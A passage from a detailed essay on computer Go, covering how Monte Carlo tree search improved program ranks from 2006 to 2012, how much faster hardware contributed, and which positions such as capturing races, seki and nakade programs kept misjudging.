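Programs gained four grades in the first year, which would have taken 4.4 years at the 1990s rate. That gain accounts for about three and a half of the five years by which programs beat the trend. The gain may have taken closer to 18 months, since Coulom reported Crazy Stone's rank in November 2007. From 2007 to 2012, programs gained six more grades, or 1.2 a year. An error of one grade at either end would change that figure by 0.2, so the rate is hard to distinguish from the 0.9 grades a year of the 1990s.

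Progress averaged two grades a year in the three years up to 2009 and 1.3 a year in the next three, which suggests that it was slowing. The rates depend on which of Zen's accounts one follows. In fast games, Zen briefly reached 3 dan in 2009 and reached 6 dan in 2012, which gives 2.7 grades a year in the first half and one a year in the second, an even sharper slowdown.

In slower games, progress sped up instead. In August 2010, when Zen's fast account held 3 dan, the account Zen19N ran the same program with 30 minutes of main time. *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* places Zen19N on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan at that point. By March 2012 it was 5 dan, a gain of about 4½ grades in 19 months, whereas programs had needed four years to gain the previous 5½. Zen19N's hardware may have changed in between, so better software may not explain the whole gain. Still, the ranks don't clearly show that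 programs improved more slowly after 2009.

### How fast the new method itself improved

MCTS programs improved much faster than the best programs of the 1990s had. By Coulom's account, Crazy Stone climbed from about 30 kyu to 2 kyu on the full board in under two years. At the 1990s rate, those 28 grades would have taken 31 years.

For 24 of those 28 grades, however, Crazy Stone was catching up with programs that already existed. The level of the best program of any kind rose from 6 kyu to 2 kyu in the same period. The 1990s trend also describes the best programs, so the comparable figure is four grades.

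The lowest grades are also the easiest to gain. According to the product page for *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12*, from David Fotland's company Smart Games, most people who study seriously and have stronger opponents can reach 10 kyu in about a year and 1 dan in three to five. A beginner therefore gains the first twenty grades or so in a year and needs two to four more years for the next ten. Still, programmers improved MCTS by 28 grades quickly once they had the basic search, while the classical programs had taken decades to gain the same grades.

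### Many Faces before and after MCTS

Comparing a program before and after its author rebuilt it with MCTS shows the jump more clearly than comparing the best programs of different years, which may also differ in author and code. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* charts when strong programs reached each KGS rank and marks the classical versions of the same programs. Many Faces is the best documented of the rebuilt programs.

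| Version of Many Faces | Type | Evidence of its strength |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | classical | 8 kyu certificate from the organisers of a championship in Japan |
| 11, released by 2002 | classical | 6 kyu diploma from the Japanese Go Association, 8 kyu on the server NNGS |
| unreleased, October 2005 | classical | about two stones stronger than version 11 |
| 12, at release | MCTS with classical knowledge | about 2 kyu |
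| 12, after updates | MCTS with classical knowledge | above 1 dan on KGS |

The source for version 9's certificate is the British Go Association's review *Many Faces of Go, version 9.0*. If the two Japanese awards are comparable, Many Faces gained two grades between versions 9 and 11. Those versions came out at most seven years apart, so the gain was at least about 0.3 grades a year.

Fotland made further progress before he turned to MCTS. He wrote in a mailing-list post, *Gifu Exhibition game* (2005), that his latest experimental version had beaten version 11 in 85% of 40 test games, by an average of 25 points. He took this as a gain of about two stones. Under the Elo formula, an 85% score is a lead of about 300 Elo points, or a little over two grades at 134 points each, which is consistent with his estimate. With only 40 games, the true lead could be anywhere from one grade to three and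 a half.

A gain of two stones in about three years is faster than the third of a grade a year that the best classical programs seem to have gained between 2000 and 2006. Testing against a single familiar opponent may exaggerate the improvement, but the result suggests that programs made some progress in the years before MCTS.

Smart Games reports that combining the new search with the old program's Go knowledge "led immediately to over five stones increase in playing strength", and that version 12 was eventually more than seven stones stronger than version 11. Enzenberger and Müller (2009), in *Fuego*, also put the gain at five stones, but they cite Fotland, so this isn't independent evidence.

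It isn't clear which classical version Fotland used as the baseline for the five stones. MCTS added all five if he used his latest experimental version, but only about three if he used version 11, because the classical program had already gained the other two by 2005. KGS ranks offer a rough check. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* puts the classical Many Faces at 6 kyu on the server, and version 12 later ranked above 1 dan there after hundreds of games. That gain of at least six grades includes every improvement Fotland made after the switch.

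He kept improving it after its release. In the forum thread *Strength of MFoG Ver12 Registered?*, Mike Novack put version 12 at about 2 kyu when it first came out and at 1 dan on a decent home computer after the latest update. Smart Games' *Many Faces of Go Version 12 Free Download* advertises a top level of 1 kyu, presumably from between those two versions. So on a home computer, the first release was about four grades above the classical program's 6 kyu, and updates added another two.

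The new search wasn't the only thing that changed:

- Hardware: Novack thought version 12 would play at 2 or 3 dan on a very powerful workstation. It won all 12 of its games on the full board at the 2008 Computer Olympiad, but *13th Computer Olympiad, Go* lists its hardware as a 32-core cluster. On two cores at the Cotsen Open that September, it played at about 3 kyu, only three grades above the classical version.
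- Go knowledge: version 12 used rules and patterns that Fotland had built up since the 1980s. *Forty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament* reports that Many Faces played worse on more than 32 cores, whereas MoGo, which had much less built-in knowledge, kept improving. Fotland thought that even 32 cores were too fast, because with so many playouts the program's knowledge had less effect.
- Time limits: Many Faces did better on KGS when games allowed 10 seconds a move than when each player had 30 minutes in all.

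These changes rule out a single figure for what MCTS added to Many Faces. The estimates fall between three and six grades, or about three to seven years of progress at the 1990s rate. The best programs of 2006 and 2007 were four grades apart, which is within this range, although that gap is between different programs.

GNU Go benefited much less from a similar change. Enzenberger and Müller report that its then-recent versions combined the classical program with Monte Carlo search but were several hundred Elo points weaker than the best programs.

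### A jump or a steady climb?

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* says that ranks have "jumped" since 2006. Enzenberger and Müller claimed in 2009 that computer Go had made more progress in three years than in the two decades before. This is somewhat exaggerated for the full board. Programs gained about 6½ grades in the fifteen years from 1991, when Goliath was ranked 12½ kyu, to 2006, and then six more by 2009. Three years of MCTS therefore brought roughly as much progress as the previous fifteen years, but less than the previous twenty. The claim is easier to defend on 9×9, where programs were already winning some even games against professionals.

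Grace used many of the same ranks but reached a different conclusion. She found a long-run average gain of one stone a year, and progress in the six areas of computing she studied tended to be incremental, with fairly smooth curves on a scale of years. Zen's rank on KGS rose by close to one dan a year. The list of KGS ranks on Sensei's Library, which she used as a check, also showed a gain of about a stone a year.

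Neither source covers the moment when MCTS overtook the classical programs. Zen's ranks begin in 2009, and Grace's chart of the Sensei's Library list begins in 2007, when Crazy Stone and MoGo were already at 2 kyu. Her best evidence for the earlier period, the Ing Challenge, ends in 2000. For the years in between, she had only educated guesses and patchy tournament data. A sudden rise of four grades could easily go unnoticed in such data, and also in a thirty-year average, where it adds only about 0.13 grades a year.

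The history of Many Faces fits both a steady trend and a sudden jump. Version 11 came out by 2002, and *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* mentions the MCTS version at 1 dan in August 2010. If the program had gained a little over seven stones by then, it improved by an average of about 0.9 stones a year, the same rate as in the 1990s. But three to five of those stones came when Fotland switched the search to MCTS.

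Players who followed the programs on KGS mostly said they improved steadily. One member wrote in yoyoma's thread in March 2012 that many people had expected programs to jump into the dan ranks and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened". He attributed the continuing progress to incremental changes. His description fits the years after 2007, when programs gained about 1.2 grades a year.

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeated Grace's figures years later, so it adds no new evidence about the first years of MCTS. It includes a warning that the figures don't account for anything after 2013.

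Whether 2006–2007 counts as a sudden break depends on how large and how fast a gain must be to qualify. Four grades in a year was more than four times the average pace of the 1990s, but the smallest handicap with which a program had won the Ing Challenge fell by the same amount in 1995, from 17 stones to 13. Part of that drop was an artefact of who was playing, but it shows that the measured strength of the best programs could change by four stones in a year without a new method like MCTS.

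A stricter test would require ten years of earlier progress in a single year. At 0.9 grades a year, that means nine grades, and the four-grade rise from 6 kyu to 2 kyu falls well short. At a third of a grade a year, it means a little over three grades, and the same rise passes. The change therefore counts as a sharp break or a fast year, depending on whether it is compared with the 1990s or with the years from 2000 to 2006.

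The change in pace is harder to dispute. Programs gained perhaps two grades in the six years before 2006 and ten in the next six. Even without the first of those later years, they gained 1.2 grades a year. A 2006 forecast based on the most recent years would have predicted about 4 kyu for 2012, and one based on the 1990s rate about 1 kyu. Both would have been at least four grades too low.

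## How much of the gain came from faster computers?

The best programs also had far more powerful computers in 2012 than in 2006. Zen first held 5 dan on a cluster with 26 processor cores, while the classical programs of 2006 ran on home computers. Grace considered the evidence consistent with faster hardware causing about half of computer Go's progress over three decades. From 2006 to 2012, faster computers explain at most four to six of the ten grades that programs gained, and more likely two to four. Without MCTS, faster computers would probably have produced almost none of those grades.

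### Why classical programs couldn't use the extra power

If processor power doubles every two years, the rate assumed on computer-go.info, a program had eight times as much in 2006 as in 2000. At best, alpha-beta search examines about the square root of the number of possible move sequences. In that case, searching one move deeper takes about 6 times the work in chess and about 14 times in Go, where a typical position has some 200 legal moves. Eight times the power therefore lets a chess program search slightly more than one move deeper and a Go program slightly less than one.

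Classical programs searched only a few candidate moves. A faster processor let them examine more positions, but they applied the same hand-written rules and repeated the same mistakes. Extra power did help with tactics. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud note in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that programs used more specialised local searches as computers got faster. In their view, though, evaluation remained the main obstacle.

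An MCTS program can use any amount of extra computing time. Suppose two moves have true win rates of 52% and 50% in playouts. After 1,000 playouts each, the typical error in the measured difference is 2.2 percentage points, so the program ranks the moves wrongly about one time in five. After 8,000 playouts each, the typical error falls to 0.8 points, and the program ranks them wrongly less than one time in a hundred. The extra playouts also enlarge the tree, so sensible moves make up more of each simulated game.

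### How much strength does a doubling add?

In 2008, Don Dailey measured how playing strength changed with the number of playouts, using MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. At the lowest level, he gave FatMan 1,024 playouts per move and MoGo 64, which made them about equally strong. Each level after that doubled the playouts of both. The study stopped when MoGo reached 524,288 playouts per move, after thirteen doublings. Ratings rose with more playouts, but by less at the higher levels.

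*PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) reports a similar test on the full board. The program Pachi played 5,000 games against Fuego at each of several settings, from 15,625 to 8 million playouts per move, while Fuego always had 550,000. Pachi gained about 100 Elo points per doubling of its playouts where the two programs had equal computing time, and still gained about 50 at the top of the range. Testing one higher setting would have required 5,000 games of more than nine hours each, or over five years of machine time.

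Grace reads both studies as showing gains of roughly 100 points per doubling, with diminishing returns. Coulom's 2007 test on the full board suggests a somewhat lower value. Quadrupling Crazy Stone's time improved its result against GNU Go by about 140 points, or 70 per doubling. With 192 games at each setting, the true value could be from about 35 to 105 per doubling.

### Why games between versions of one program mislead

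In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues tested MoGo against copies of itself with half as many playouts. The Elo columns show the win rates from these games converted to Elo.

| Playouts per move | Wins on 9×9 | Implied Elo gain | Wins on 19×19 | Implied Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 155 | 90.5% | 390 |
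| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 135 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 120 | 80.2% | 245 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 80 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain from doubling the number of playouts shrinks as that number grows on both boards, but much faster on the full board. Researchers usually test with few playouts to save time, so their results can overstate the gain from a doubling in a serious game.

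Games like these also tend to overstate how much extra playouts help against other opponents. Two versions of one program use the same playout rules and so misjudge many of the same positions. The version with more playouts finds most of what the other finds and a little more, which is enough to win many games. A different opponent can reach positions that both versions misjudge, where the extra playouts may not help.

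When Baudiš and Gailly gave Pachi two cores instead of one, it gained 380 points against its one-core version but only 150 against Fuego. Grace converts a gain of 100 points per doubling of computing power into a 65% chance of beating the same program with half the power. Pachi's 380 points correspond to a chance of about 90%. The percentages differ because the 100 points came from games against a different program.

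The gain against people is probably smaller still, but there is little evidence. Bourki and colleagues say this is widely known but give no figures. They cite Hideki Kato, whose MCTS program stopped improving against GNU Go as its playouts increased. In *Go questions*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, Coulom notes that Dailey's study used only computer opponents, on the 9×9 board. He guesses that returns diminish faster against people, but says he has very little data.

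### Sharing the search between processors

The simplest way to use several cores is to let each run its own playouts while all of them update one tree in shared memory. But the cores tend to choose the same path. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 playouts, move B has won 58 of 100, and the program always follows the higher win rate. Cores that start before any new result arrives will all choose A.

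Programmers avoid this with a virtual loss. Each core records a loss for the moves it is about to follow and corrects the record when its playout ends. In the example, A's win rate drops to 60/101 after the first core chooses it and to 60/104, or 57.7%, after the fourth, so the fifth core tries B instead. Pachi adds six losses at a time, so the second core would switch to B.

Playouts run in parallel help a program less than the same number run in sequence. A program that runs 100 playouts one after another can use the results of the first 99 to choose where the last one goes. If it runs all 100 at once, it chooses every path without knowing any of the other results. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* points out that in the extreme case the program builds no tree and is doing plain Monte Carlo search.

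On a single machine, the loss from dividing the search among cores can be very small. Pachi with 22 cores played as well as a one-core version with 21.7 times as much thinking time, which is within the margin of error of perfect scaling.

Separate machines are harder to combine because a network is too slow for them to share one tree. In MoGo's cluster version, each machine grew its own tree. About three times a second, the machines averaged their results for positions near the top of the tree that had received at least 5% of the playouts. The machines duplicated much of each other's work, but sharing results during the search still helped. With 40 machines and two seconds per move, a version that did this won 94% of its full-board games against one that combined results only at the end.

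Pachi's machines used an ordinary office network and exchanged results only for the candidate moves in the current position. Going from 2 machines to 64 gained 200 Elo points against Fuego, or 40 per doubling. Baudiš and Gailly's conference slides, *Pachi* (2011), give 200 points as the most that extra machines added. A single machine would have needed only 4 to 16 times the computing power for the same gain, instead of the 32 times that came from adding machines.

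The strongest programs didn't always have the most hardware. MoGo's 800 cores in 2008 were about 30 times as many as Zen's cluster had in 2011, yet MoGo needed a nine-stone handicap to beat an 8 dan professional. Pachi ran on 1,408 cores across 64 machines and held 3 dan on KGS when Zen held 5 dan. The extra hardware did help Pachi in individual events. In one 2011 tournament, it earned eight championship points and Zen earned five. According to *Seventy-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, Zen was running on a single eight-core Mac.

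### An upper bound

At one doubling every two years, processor power doubled three times between 2006 and 2012. Going from one core to Zen's 26 adds another 4.7 doublings, for a total of 7.7, or about 200 times the computing power. At 100 Elo points per doubling, that is worth 770 points. At the working rate of 130 to 200 points per grade, this is 3.9 to 5.9 grades, or roughly half of the ten that programs gained.

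The table shows how the estimate changes under less generous assumptions, one at a time.

| Assumption | Elo points | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points for every doubling | 770 | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| Only 40 points for each doubling across Zen's six PCs | 615 | 3.1 to 4.7 |
| Each core only twice as fast in 2012 as in 2006 | 570 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| 50 points for every doubling | 385 | 1.9 to 3.0 |

Three doublings in speed is probably too high an assumption because manufacturers increased processor power partly by adding cores, which the estimate counts separately. Coulom's test machine in 2007 ran at 2.2 GHz, and the Mac that Zen used in 2011 ran at 2.26 GHz. Newer cores did more work per cycle, but probably not eight times as much.

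The 26 cores are also a generous choice. Zen used them in fast games in 2011, but the ten-grade total is based on its 5 dan rank in slower games in 2012, and the accounts don't specify the hardware for those games.

Pachi's ranks against people suggest that a KGS grade is worth more than the 70 or so points that Baudiš and Gailly measured for a handicap stone against Fuego. At 70 points per stone, the hardware share would seem much larger, since 770 points would be eleven stones, more than the whole gain. But Pachi held 1 dan with eight threads on a desktop processor and 3 dan on the large cluster, a difference of two grades. Based on the tests against Fuego, the cluster should have been about 350 points stronger, which would be five grades at 70 points each but about two or three at the working rate.

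The same ranks are the best direct evidence of how much hardware helped against human players. Pachi's cluster had 176 times as many threads, or 7.5 doublings, close to the 7.7 in the estimate for Zen. Zen probably gained more than two grades from hardware, because most of Pachi's doublings came from adding machines, which is the least efficient way to add power.

Hardware accounts for less of the jump in the first year. One year of faster processors added about 50 points. Even if the 2007 programs also used four cores instead of one, the total gain from hardware would be 250 points, or one to two of the four grades gained.

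### Why the shares don't add up

These estimates apply to a program that already uses MCTS. They can't be used to assign hardware a fixed share of the gain, as the combinations below show.

| | One core of 2006 | 26 cores of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical program | 6 kyu | about 6 kyu |
| MCTS program of 2012 | 2 kyu to 1 dan | 5 dan |

The upper right entry assumes that classical programs would still have gained almost nothing from faster processors after 2006. The lower left entry subtracts the upper bound of four to six grades from 5 dan. If the computer changes first, hardware adds nothing and the new method adds all ten grades. If the method changes first, it adds four to six grades and hardware adds the rest. Both orders are equally valid, so hardware's share can range from zero to about half.

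Grace's estimate of about half has the same problem. The studies she used measured MCTS programs, and their results don't apply to the classical programs that led the field for most of the thirty years she covered. The method had much less influence on the value of hardware in chess, where programs could use faster processors throughout. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs to computing power.

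Faster hardware also changed how much Go knowledge helped MCTS programs. Removing the 3×3 patterns from Pachi's playouts lowered its rating by 324 points at about 5,000 playouts per move, 447 at 20,000 and 502 at 250,000. Pachi played GNU Go in the first test and Fuego in the other two, so only the last two results are directly comparable. On 9×9, however, patterns helped MoGo less as playouts increased.

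Programmers also designed their programs for the computers they had. With 1/200 of the computing power, Zen would have run only a few dozen of its slow playouts per move, and might have lost more than the upper bound of six grades. Ojima would presumably have written simpler playouts for a computer that slow.

Faster computers also made it easier to improve the programs, because changes could be tested more quickly. Baudiš and Gailly tuned more than 80 parameters in Pachi, and at most one experiment in ten made it stronger. At their slowest standard setting, a move took about four seconds, so a test of 5,000 games, at 250 moves each, would have taken one machine nearly two months.

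## Which positions did these programs keep misjudging?

Some mistakes remained no matter how many playouts a program ran. In 2010 Fuego could run millions of playouts and still rate its chances at 50% or more in games it had clearly lost. Most of these errors involved local fights that the playouts usually got wrong.

### How one fight distorts the whole search

Suppose White has a group that is safe as long as White answers every attack correctly. The playout rules produce the right answers in 60% of playouts, and in the other 40% Black kills the group. Whatever move Black considers, even one in a distant corner, about 40% of the playouts still end with the white group dead, and running more playouts doesn't correct this.

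The tree can correct the error only in lines it follows to the end of the fight. If Black attacks at once, the tree grows along the attack and finds White's answers. But if the players first exchange moves elsewhere, the resulting position is new to the tree. The position's value again comes from playouts in which the group dies 40% of the time, and the program has to search the fight again. Couëtoux and colleagues point out that a full-board search can't reuse its earlier work on one area, because every result belongs to a particular full-board position. A human player works out a fight once and returns to it only if something relevant changes.

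A second fight multiplies the work. Suppose each fight takes six moves to settle, and the player to move always has three plausible moves in it. A search confined to one fight has 3^6, or 729, sequences to consider, so two separate searches have 1,458. A full-board search must also allow for switching between the fights. There are 924 ways to interleave six moves in one with six in the other, which gives

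924 × 3^12 ≈ 491 million sequences.

Even if good pruning reduced each search to the square root of its size, the full-board search would still have about 22,000 sequences, while the two local searches would have 54 in total.

A second fight also makes the playouts less accurate. Huang and Müller give an example in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. White needs two groups to live, and each survives 60% of playouts, so both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The program therefore puts Black's chances at 64% in a lost game. If the tree search resolves one fight, the estimate falls to 40%, and it approaches zero only when the search has resolved both.

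### Capturing races, seki and nakade

In a capturing race, neither of two opposing groups can make two eyes or escape, so each has to capture the other first. The simplest races depend only on the number of liberties. If both groups have eight, the player to move wins by a single move and must start immediately. If one has eight and the other six, the player with eight wins even if the opponent moves first, so a move there is wasted. Couëtoux and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no MCTS program could reliably tell these two cases apart.

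A person can count the liberties, but a program has to search through the orders in which the players might fill them. In the race with eight liberties each, White can fill Black's liberties in 40,320 orders, and Black can fill seven of White's in just as many, which makes about 1.6 billion sequences with the same result. Many programs recognised when different orders led to the same position, which leaves about 24,000 positions, but every exchange elsewhere on the board creates another set. Learned patterns don't help, because a move that fills a liberty usually looks bad in every other respect. According to Rimmel and colleagues, playouts may give each side about a 50% chance of winning a race that one side has clearly won.

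Seki is a standoff in which two opposing groups share liberties and neither side can safely fill one. For example, suppose a black group and a white group have two shared liberties and no others. If Black fills one, each group has one liberty left, and White captures first. Both players should therefore leave the area alone, and both groups live. But playouts continue until the players run out of moves, and without a special rule one of them will eventually fill a shared liberty and lose its group.

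RAVE can make this worse. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position where Fuego missed the only winning move, which would have avoided a seki. The move worked only if White played it immediately. In many playouts, a player filled another liberty first, and the same move then left White's own stones in atari. RAVE counted those playouts too, so it gave the move a very low value.

A nakade is a killing move inside a group's eye space. If a group's only eye space is three empty points in a row, its owner can play in the middle to make two eyes and live. If the opponent plays there first, the group can never make two eyes and is dead. MoGo often evaluated such dead groups as alive, and its tree search didn't correct the error because the win rate hardly changed until the players had made several moves inside the space. Human opponents found this weakness. Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues (2009) explain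 in *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that it almost never showed up in MoGo's games against itself, which its programmers relied on for development.

Programs also mishandled ko, a position where players could capture single stones back and forth forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player who wants to continue the fight first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer. Good players save these threats, but Couëtoux and colleagues found that most MCTS programs used them up early, partly because averaging overrates a threat with only one good reply. The harm might not appear until much later in the game, which the programs evaluated only through poor-quality playouts.

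### Huang and Müller's tests

Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs on 9×9 positions that contained either two safe groups or a seki. They ran the MCTS programs with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts per move, doubling the number each time.

The two-safe-groups set had 15 positions, all with Black to play and lost for Black. White had two groups that a competent player could keep alive but that often died in playouts. Each position also had two control versions, one for each white group, in which extra stones made that group so solid that playouts would hardly ever kill it. In informal trials with Fuego, Huang and Müller adjusted the difficulty so that its tree search could mostly resolve one fight but not two.

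A program passed a position if it put Black's winning chances at or below a threshold. The thresholds tested were 50%, 40% and 30%. Without tree search, a program passes a control at the 50% threshold if its one doubtful group survives in at least half of the playouts. If there are two doubtful groups, each has to survive in 71% of playouts. At the 30% threshold, the required survival rates rise to 70% for one group and 84% for each of two.

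Seven of the programs could report their estimates. Most of them failed more than half of the two-group positions, even at the 50% threshold. At 30%, Fuego solved none with 128,000 playouts, and Gomorra, a program from the University of Paderborn, solved only one at any setting. Fuego, Gomorra, Pachi, Many Faces and Steenvreter all did much better on the controls. Zen was by far the best and solved most of the two-group positions.

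Fuego's failures partly reflect the test's design, because its search was used to set the difficulty. Also, Black was lost in every position, including the controls, so a program that underrated Black everywhere would have scored well.

The seki test avoids the second problem because programs had to find a winning move for White, which was sometimes a pass. The table gives the best result that Huang and Müller report for each program, out of 33 positions.

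| Program | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| Zen | 33 |
| Steenvreter | 33 |
| Many Faces | 32 |
| Aya | 32 |
| Crazy Stone | 30 |
| GNU Go | 29 |
| Fuego | about half |

Only Aya improved clearly with more playouts, from 27 with 1,000 to 32 with 128,000. If the other programs had been solving these positions by full-board search, 128 times as many playouts should have helped them far more. Huang and Müller concluded that the best programs apparently already solved most problems of both kinds in their playouts. They inferred this from the programs' behaviour, but it fits what was known of Zen, whose playouts were slow and used a lot of Go knowledge. Fuego's playouts contained no knowledge of seki. GNU Go, which had a lot of hand-written knowledge, did almost as well as Crazy Stone.

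### How these errors lost games

Müller (2010), in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, traced several of Fuego's defeats to the same faults. In a 9×9 game, the 4-dan professional Ping-Chiang Chou built two safe groups and had effectively won by move 12. Fuego, running on 56 cores, estimated its chances of winning at around 50% for the next thirty moves. Its estimate rose after one of Chou's groups lived in seki, and Müller had to resign for it.

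In a 13×13 game against an amateur 6 dan, Fuego was behind by about 26½ points to 18 after move 117, but after more than 3 million playouts it estimated its chance of winning at 60%. Müller checked who owned each point at the end of the playouts. White had already won a capturing race in the top left, yet kept those points in only about 60% of playouts. Black captured safe white stones in the bottom left in about 62% of playouts. Increasing the number of playouts from 10,000 to 10 million reduced the first error but not the second.

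He also followed a single playout from this position. Early on, an accidental exchange endangered a safe white block, and Fuego's rules could produce the saving move only by chance. White lost the block, then lost another group by playing random moves inside its eye space. The players handled several similar fights correctly afterwards, but these two losses were enough to give Black the game.

Fuego's third 9×9 loss was to Zhou Junxun. At move 36, Zhou knew he was losing and thought for a long time about how to set a trap. Fuego fell into it at move 40. At move 46, after 10 million playouts, Fuego still estimated its chances in the resulting capturing race at 67%, because it predicted that it would get the key point. When Zhou took that point five moves later, the estimate fell to 45%. The University of Alberta's *Barcelona, 2010* reports that all of Fuego's losses there involved several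 simultaneous evaluation errors.

MoGo's programmers and their Taiwanese colleagues had seen similar failures at Jeju in August 2009, when Zhou won all three of his seven-stone games. Rimmel and colleagues report that he took all four corners against Many Faces, three against Zen and most against MoGo, then invaded the large areas the programs had outlined in the centre. Zen was still doing well at move 65, but didn't defend its corners. Zen and MoGo also each lost a capturing race in the upper right, and MoGo detected its loss only after Zhou had played the race out completely.

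The programs may have preferred the centre because stones that invade it at random seldom survive in playouts, which makes a loosely outlined area look like secure territory. They also overestimated their attacks. In a four-stone game against the amateur 6 dan Shen-Su Chang, MoGo kept trying to kill two stones that it couldn't capture, and lost the upper centre as a result. Fuego won its four-stone game against him, but only after he misplayed an invasion that should have won. Rimmel and colleagues thought the most important weakness of the time was probably the handling of capturing races and seki. They relied on expert comments on a handful of games, which show how programs lost but not how often each fault decided a game.

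### Why programs played slackly when far ahead

MCTS programs count wins and ignore the margin. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kierulf, 2015) describes this as good risk management, since the program plays safely when ahead and takes risks when behind. But when nearly every playout is a win, the program has trouble telling good moves from bad ones.

Suppose a good move raises the win rate from 50% to 58% in an even position, but only from 99.0% to 99.3% when the program is far ahead. With 1,000 playouts for each move, the program will almost always identify the better move in the even position, but when it is far ahead, it will rank the moves wrongly almost one time in four.

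Althofer (2008), in *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations*, isolated this effect in a simple race. Each player has one stone in a separate lane and moves it one or two squares per turn, and the first to reach the end wins. Black starts six squares from the goal, so a single step on the first move is always a mistake. Both players used plain Monte Carlo search without a tree, with 16 playouts per move. When White had five squares to go, which made the race close, Black began with a single step in 4% of games. When White had ten, Black did so in 49%, about as often as by random choice. Black also made this mistake more often when far behind, in 18% of games when White had three squares to go.

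Black won the ten-square race every time despite its slow steps. Such steps are more dangerous in Go, where a program may give away points when its apparent lead comes only from misjudging a group. Handicap games are particularly prone to this, since the program starts far ahead and nearly all its early moves look like wins. Althofer mentions dynamic komi as a possible remedy, though his experiment didn't test it. The program changes the komi used in its playouts so that the game appears close, which makes the differences between moves visible again.

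### Repairs to the playouts

MoGo's programmers added a separate playout rule for each weakness they found. For nakade, the program looked for an enclosed space of exactly three points next to the last move and played in its middle. Another rule dealt with approach moves, which a player must make first when a direct attack would leave the attacking stones in atari. Under this rule, when a pattern suggested a move that would put MoGo's own stones in atari, the program replaced it half the time with a connection to another group, if one was available.

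Their third rule, "fill the board", made playouts more varied. With few stones on the board, the patterns matched only near the last move, so many playouts began in much the same way. The new rule picked a few points at random and played on the first one whose eight neighbours were all empty. Chaslot and colleagues tested each rule by playing MoGo with the rule against MoGo without it. The last column shows their results converted to Elo points.

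| Rule | Board | Playouts or time per move | Wins | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakade | 9×9 | 10,000 | 52.8% | 20 |
| Nakade | 9×9 | 45 seconds on eight cores | 66.2% | 115 |
| Nakade | 19×19 | 100,000 | 53.2% | 20 |
| Approach moves | 9×9 | 20,000 | 52.7% | 20 |
| Approach moves | 19×19 | 50,000 | 54.7% | 35 |
| Fill the board | 9×9 | 100,000 | 55.2% | 35 |
| Fill the board | 19×19 | 10,000 | 49.3% | −5 |
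| Fill the board | 19×19 | 200,000 | 78.4% | 225 |

Games between versions of one program tend to overstate gains, so the 225-point gain would probably be smaller against other opponents. The nakade rule may be an exception, because people who knew about the weakness could aim for it. Even with the first two rules, MoGo still misjudged more complicated nakade positions and most capturing races.

MoGo, Many Faces and Fuego also had rules for groups with two liberties. If filling one of the liberties left the group with no way to escape, the attacker played there, and the defender had a matching rule to prevent it. Both sides need a rule because improving only one side's play can make the evaluation worse. Suppose Black finds the right attack on a safe white group in half of all playouts, and White then finds the answer half the time. The group dies in 25% of playouts. If a new rule lets Black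 find the attack in 90% of playouts while White defends as before, the group dies in 45%, which is even further from the correct value of 0%.

A stronger playout player may also repeat the same few sequences, which reduces the variety that averaging depends on. Chaslot and colleagues found that many attempts to strengthen MoGo's playouts weakened the program as a whole. Müller wrote a fix that greatly improved Fuego's handling of seki, but he left it out because it slightly weakened the program overall.

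### Local search and adaptive playouts

Searching each fight separately would keep the number of move sequences from multiplying. Programs could already do this for endgame puzzles and small, isolated life-and-death problems, but Couëtoux and colleagues knew of no full-board MCTS program that had done it successfully. Real fights are seldom completely separate. For example, a ladder that starts in one corner can decide a capturing race in the opposite corner.

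Coulom proposed a statistic called criticality to help programs find the fights that matter. It measures how closely owning a point goes together with winning the playout:

criticality = v/N − (w·W + b·B)/N²

where

- N is the number of playouts,
- v is the number won by whoever owned the point at the end,
- W and B are the numbers won by White and Black, and
- w and b are the numbers in which White and Black owned the point.

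If each side wins 500 of 1,000 playouts and owns the point in 500, the second term is 0.5. A point whose owner always wins then has a criticality of 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, while a point with no bearing on the result scores zero. Points held by the groups in a decisive capturing race should therefore score high. But Rimmel and colleagues report that criticality improved MoGo only very slightly, and Ojima tried it in Zen without success.

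Other programmers tried to adapt playouts during the game. One method recorded which reply to a move had recently led to a win and reused it in later playouts. Another evolved playout rules for the position on the board and gave promising results on life-and-death problems. Couëtoux and colleagues say that the early gains came from relatively simple programs and that nobody had publicly reproduced them in more complex ones.

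Graf, Schaefers and Platzner, in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, developed a way to detect and analyse capturing races (semeai) during the search. But in a mailing-list message that October, Schaefers (2013) wrote that the regular version of Gomorra didn't use the method yet, and that applying it to improve the search was still a subject of research. Two years later, Kierulf still described the top programs as weak in positions with several complicated fights at once.

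## Did progress slow after 2012, and what ended the slowdown?

Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in March 2012, in fast games, and 7 dan in late January 2016. That is about a quarter of a grade a year, compared with 1.7 grades a year from 2006 to 2012. Crazy Stone improved slightly faster, rising from 5 dan in January 2012 to 6 dan in March 2014. Both rates are close to the third of a grade a year that classical programs gained just before MCTS.

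### Ranks and matches from 2012 to 2015

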